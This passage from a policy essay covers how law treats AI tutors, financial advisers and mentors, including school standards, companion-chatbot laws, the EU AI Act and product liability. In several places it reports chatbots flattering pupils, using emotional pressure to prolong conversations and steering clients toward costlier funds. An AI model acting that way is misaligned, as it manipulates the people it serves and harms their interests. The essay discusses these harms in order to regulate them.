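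Neither bill appears to have become law, and bills not passed by the end of 2026 lapse with the session. At an Assembly hearing on 1 December, Person said nothing would prevent another district from doing the same tomorrow. The State Education Department's counsel, Daniel Morton-Bentley, replied that buying such products is a local decision under the state constitution. In WAMC's *Executive director of New York State School Boards Association talks AI* (2026), Robert Schneider also favoured local control, but he wanted state and federal guidance first and expected legislation.

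Both sides of this argument appeal to fairness. Assemblymember Robert Carroll told the hearing that parents in Scarsdale, a rich suburb, have political and economic power to protect their children that parents in Rochester or the South Bronx lack. In September, New York City banned AI learning tools for most pupils below high school. But Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, responded in Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) that richer children will learn to use AI at home and poor children will suffer.

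Carroll's point applies to products that could harm pupils, and Brizard's to products that help them. A state could therefore set minimum safety requirements for every district and let districts choose among the products that pass. The city's policy partly follows this approach. It makes exceptions for some disabled pupils and English learners, lets high schools try a few vetted tools, and bans emotional-support chatbots for pupils of all ages. That ban would keep a wellness coach like the one at Altus out of the city's public schools.

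### England's standards for classroom AI

England's Department for Education has focused on how a product behaves rather than on its physical form. It published safety expectations for generative AI in schools in January 2025 and turned them into product safety standards a year later. The first version dealt mainly with harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. The 2026 version added pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development, their mental health, and manipulation.

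The additions address several of the harms found in trials. A product should encourage pupils to try a problem before it gives a full answer. It should not present itself as a person, flatter pupils, or use emotional pressure to keep them talking. If a pupil shows signs of distress, it should direct them to human help and alert the school's safeguarding staff.

Applying such standards to Salamanca would have raised the right questions before the board voted. Sally's hints and alerts might have met the standards, but its lifelike skin, human name and promise to resume the previous day's chat would have needed justification. The same standards would have applied to the laptop avatar.

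The standards are weak on enforcement. They are guidance for suppliers and schools, not a licence, and the department does not test each product before a school buys it, so a head teacher has to decide whether to believe a supplier's claim to meet them. The standards also concern software, so a school that buys a robot has to check its moving parts separately.

### Financial advice inside and outside the perimeter

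Of the three roles, financial consulting comes closest to having a working authorisation system that covers machines. Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a company needs authorisation if its business includes advising people on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. A company that calls itself a technology provider still needs authorisation if its product gives this kind of advice, and giving it without authorisation is a crime.

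The regulatory perimeter is the legal line between activities that need authorisation and those that don't. Its position depends on how specific the advice is, not on how much the advice could cost the client. The client with £50,000 to invest for 20 years could get either specific or general advice from a chatbot. If it tells her to buy the fund with the higher fee, it is advising on a particular investment, and she ends up £22,300 worse off than in the cheaper fund. If it tells her to avoid shares and keep her money in savings accounts that pay 2 per cent, she ends up with about £74,300, which is £53,400 less than the cheaper fund would give her if it grew as assumed. Yet a company can offer such general guidance without authorisation.

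A customer would probably not notice whether a robot's financial advice came from an authorised firm, because the same model could speak to her through one robot in a bank branch and another in her kitchen. If the bank's robot recommends an unsuitable fund, the bank is responsible. She can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and if the bank has failed, a compensation scheme may cover part of her loss. If the kitchen robot runs on a general chatbot from an unauthorised company, she has neither protection. She may have to sue under terms of service that the company wrote to limit its liability.

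A rule could require an agent's owner to tell clients in plain words, before the agent discusses their own money, whether an ombudsman would hear a complaint about its advice. Clients could then take any lack of redress into account before acting on the advice, though the notice would not improve the advice itself.

Since April 2026 British firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", which lies between general guidance and full personal advice. An authorised firm can suggest a product to a group of people in similar circumstances, such as savers with a large sum in cash and no expensive debts. This suits an AI agent because the firm can write the rule for each group in advance, and a reviewer can check a few dozen rules more easily than a million conversations. Clients can still take complaints to the ombudsman.

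American law states the duty of loyalty more strongly but makes compensation harder to get. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of giving others securities advice for pay. Regulators and courts have long held that these advisers, including automated ones, are fiduciaries who must put the client's interest first. Brokers must act in a customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, which is a somewhat different obligation.

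Publishers are exempt from registering as investment advisers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to a newsletter that discussed shares because its advice was impersonal. A chatbot that answers a question about someone's own pension is hard to compare to a newsletter. But its owner might argue that it receives no compensation for advice if the chatbot is free or if the subscription also covers unrelated uses, such as recipes and poetry. No American court appears to have settled the point.

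The United States has no general financial ombudsman. In 1979 the Supreme Court decided that clients who sue under the Advisers Act can cancel the contract and recover what they paid the adviser, but can't claim damages for their losses. They have to seek those damages under state law or through arbitration. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule well suited to AI advisers, which would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after strong opposition from the industry.

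### Mentors and companion laws

No law requires human or machine mentors to be competent. The closest rules for machines cover companion chatbots, and legislators wrote them to prevent the worst outcomes.

California's law, in effect since January 2026, applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also publish their procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and must take measures against sexual content. An injured user can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

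If Realbotix sold its Echo robots in California, they would probably fall under this law because the company markets them for companionship, while a tutor that keeps returning to algebra probably would not. A career mentor is a less clear case, because it may be friendly and remember a pupil for years even if no one designed it to meet social needs.

New York has had a similar law since November 2025, but the attorney general enforces it and users can't sue under it. The state Senate has also passed a five-year moratorium on selling chatbot toys for small children while a task force studies the risks, according to the Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*. Governor Kathy Hochul has talked of banning such toys, and the education reporter Noelle Evans told WAMC's *WXXI’s Noelle Evans discusses New York State legislative hearing on AI* (2026) that she wouldn't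 be surprised if classroom restrictions came next.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 was stricter than California's law. It would have required a human to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user spoke of suicide. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a guardian's consent before minors could use emotional companionship services, and no obstacles to leaving a conversation. A person can give help that an automatic message with a hotline number can't, but human takeover requires enough trained staff at all hours and lets someone read private conversations.

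None of these provisions would have made GPT-4o less flattering or ensured that the pupil who wanted to drop chemistry knew what her nursing course required. A mentor can comply with them all and still give consistently bad advice. A school could partly address this by treating a machine mentor like a volunteer, with a written role, a coordinator and regular reviews, but nobody has the job of supervising a mentor used at home.

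### When is a tutor "high-risk" in Europe?

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, assess what level of education a person should receive, monitor tests for cheating, or evaluate learning outcomes, even if the results are used only to choose what a pupil studies next.

A robot tutor is probably high-risk under the Act if it marks a pupil's answers and uses the marks to choose easier or harder lessons, but probably not if it explains fractions and keeps no scores. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they build profiles of people. So the features that let a tutor adapt to a pupil tend to bring it under the stricter rules. This makes sense, because a mistaken record can hold a child back for months.

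For financial consultants, the Act's list covers systems that assess creditworthiness or set the price of life and health insurance, but not those that recommend investments, which other EU financial rules already govern. A mentor is on the list only if it reads emotions from a face or voice or does another listed task, such as assessing which level of course a pupil should take.

From December 2027, the EU will require the maker of a high-risk tutor to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The school will have to assign that oversight to staff with the right training and authority. These duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. In most cases, makers will assess their own educational products, without an outside body. The duties mostly won't apply to systems put on the market before the deadline until their design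 changes significantly, so a school buying a tutor in 2027 should write the duties into the contract.

### One injury and four possible defendants

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and holds a manufacturer liable for harm from defects even if the manufacturer was not careless. Suppose a robot tutor that goes on sale in 2027 tells a 15-year-old that she can dilute an acid without goggles. A splash damages her eye, causing her €60,000 in losses.

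| Who | What went wrong | Basis of the family's claim | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model gave a dangerous answer | Defective component | The robot maker changed the model's instructions |
| Robot maker | Nothing checked advice about laboratories | Defective product | The company sold it as a mathematics tutor |
| School | Staff used a mathematics tutor in a chemistry lesson | Negligence | The maker's brochure promised help with "all homework" |
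| Supervising teacher | He didn't notice the missing goggles | Usually a claim against the school as employer | He had 27 other pupils to watch |

Each party can blame another, and under ordinary negligence law the family might have to prove who was careless without seeing the robot's logs. The directive makes the family's case much easier to prove. The family has to show an injury, a defect and a link between them, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presumes a defect if the maker refuses. The court may also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

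If the robot maker is liable, the family can collect the whole €60,000 from it, even if the teacher was also at fault. The maker can then try to recover a share from the others. If the maker is outside the EU, the family can claim against the importer. The maker remains responsible for later updates under its control, which matters because the robot may run a different model by the end of the school year.

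Courts are less certain to treat dangerous advice as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed it had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes mere information. A robot maker could rely on that case. The family could answer that a tutor's software produces its advice for one pupil, and that giving safe answers is part of the product's purpose. I expect courts to find this argument more convincing when the robot is sold for children.

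American courts have begun to consider the same issue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that she could pursue claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

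The directive does not cover purely financial losses. If the same robot stood in a bank and steered a client into a fund that lost her €22,300, she would have to claim against the bank under financial law or contract. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a pupil who becomes depressed may have a claim, but one who gradually stops seeing friends because a robot is easier company probably won't. Today's mostly stationary robots are unlikely to cause physical injuries. They are more likely to give bad advice or create dependence, which product liability covers less well.

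### Would new rules be worth the cost?

One proposal is to license machines by role, as the law does with people. Since August 2025, Illinois has reserved therapy for licensed human professionals and barred AI from conducting therapeutic conversations with clients. A teaching licence could specify the software version, subject, age group and level of supervision. But if approval takes six months and developers update their models every two months, schools will always use old versions, some with known security faults.

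American regulators of medical devices have a partial solution. They can approve in advance a maker's plan for which changes it may make and how it will test them. An education department could do the same, and it could exempt most products from licensing, since something like a vocabulary drill needs no licence. A licence would make more sense for a tutor whose marks decide a pupil's future, a mentor that talks to children with no adult present, or an agent that can move a client's savings.

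A legal duty of loyalty would deal with harms that a safety test may miss, such as a mentor's attempts to prolong conversations. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies which hold people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors also owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users stay longer or see more adverts. But the law requires investment firms to put clients first, even though they have shareholders too.

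Deciding who the client is may be harder. Salamanca's district was the customer and its pupils were the users, while their parents had no say in the price or the instructions. A mentor might report everything a pupil tells it in confidence if it serves the school, or keep a dangerous secret if it serves the pupil. A duty of loyalty in schools would have to name the pupil as the client and list when safety comes before secrecy.

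Independent audits are expensive, but the cost per customer falls as more customers share it. An audit that costs £100,000 adds £100 per school if 1,000 schools use the product and £20,000 per school if five do. This favours large companies and could shut out a small one with a better tutor. A government could pay for the first audit of a promising product, or require less evidence for a small trial in a supervised setting. The government should also choose the auditor, because a company that picks and pays its own has an incentive to avoid strict ones.

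Compulsory insurance would compensate an injured pupil even if the robot maker had gone bankrupt. Suppose 1,000 schools each have one robot, and each robot has a 1 in 500 chance a year of causing a £200,000 claim. Claims would average £400 per school a year, and the premium would be perhaps £600 with the insurer's expenses. But the robots share a model, so a bad update could harm one pupil in each of 50 schools at once. Those claims would come to £10 million, or nearly 17 years of premiums. Insurers are wary of risks like this, and some American policies have excluded generative AI since January 2026. A workable scheme might need to cap each insurer's losses and have a public fund cover the rest.

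The cheapest proposal is to name one responsible person. British financial regulation already does this for senior managers, who can face penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. But an organisation might choose somebody junior to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In the acid accident, the teacher with 27 other pupils would be the easiest person to blame, even though they had the least control over the robot.

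The named person therefore needs the authority to refuse a purchase and switch the machine off, and the time to read the test results. In a school district, that means the superintendent or a deputy, not the robotics teacher. If New York had required this, Beehler or a colleague would have had to explain in writing, before the board voted in June, what Sally would teach, what it would store and who would respond to its alerts.
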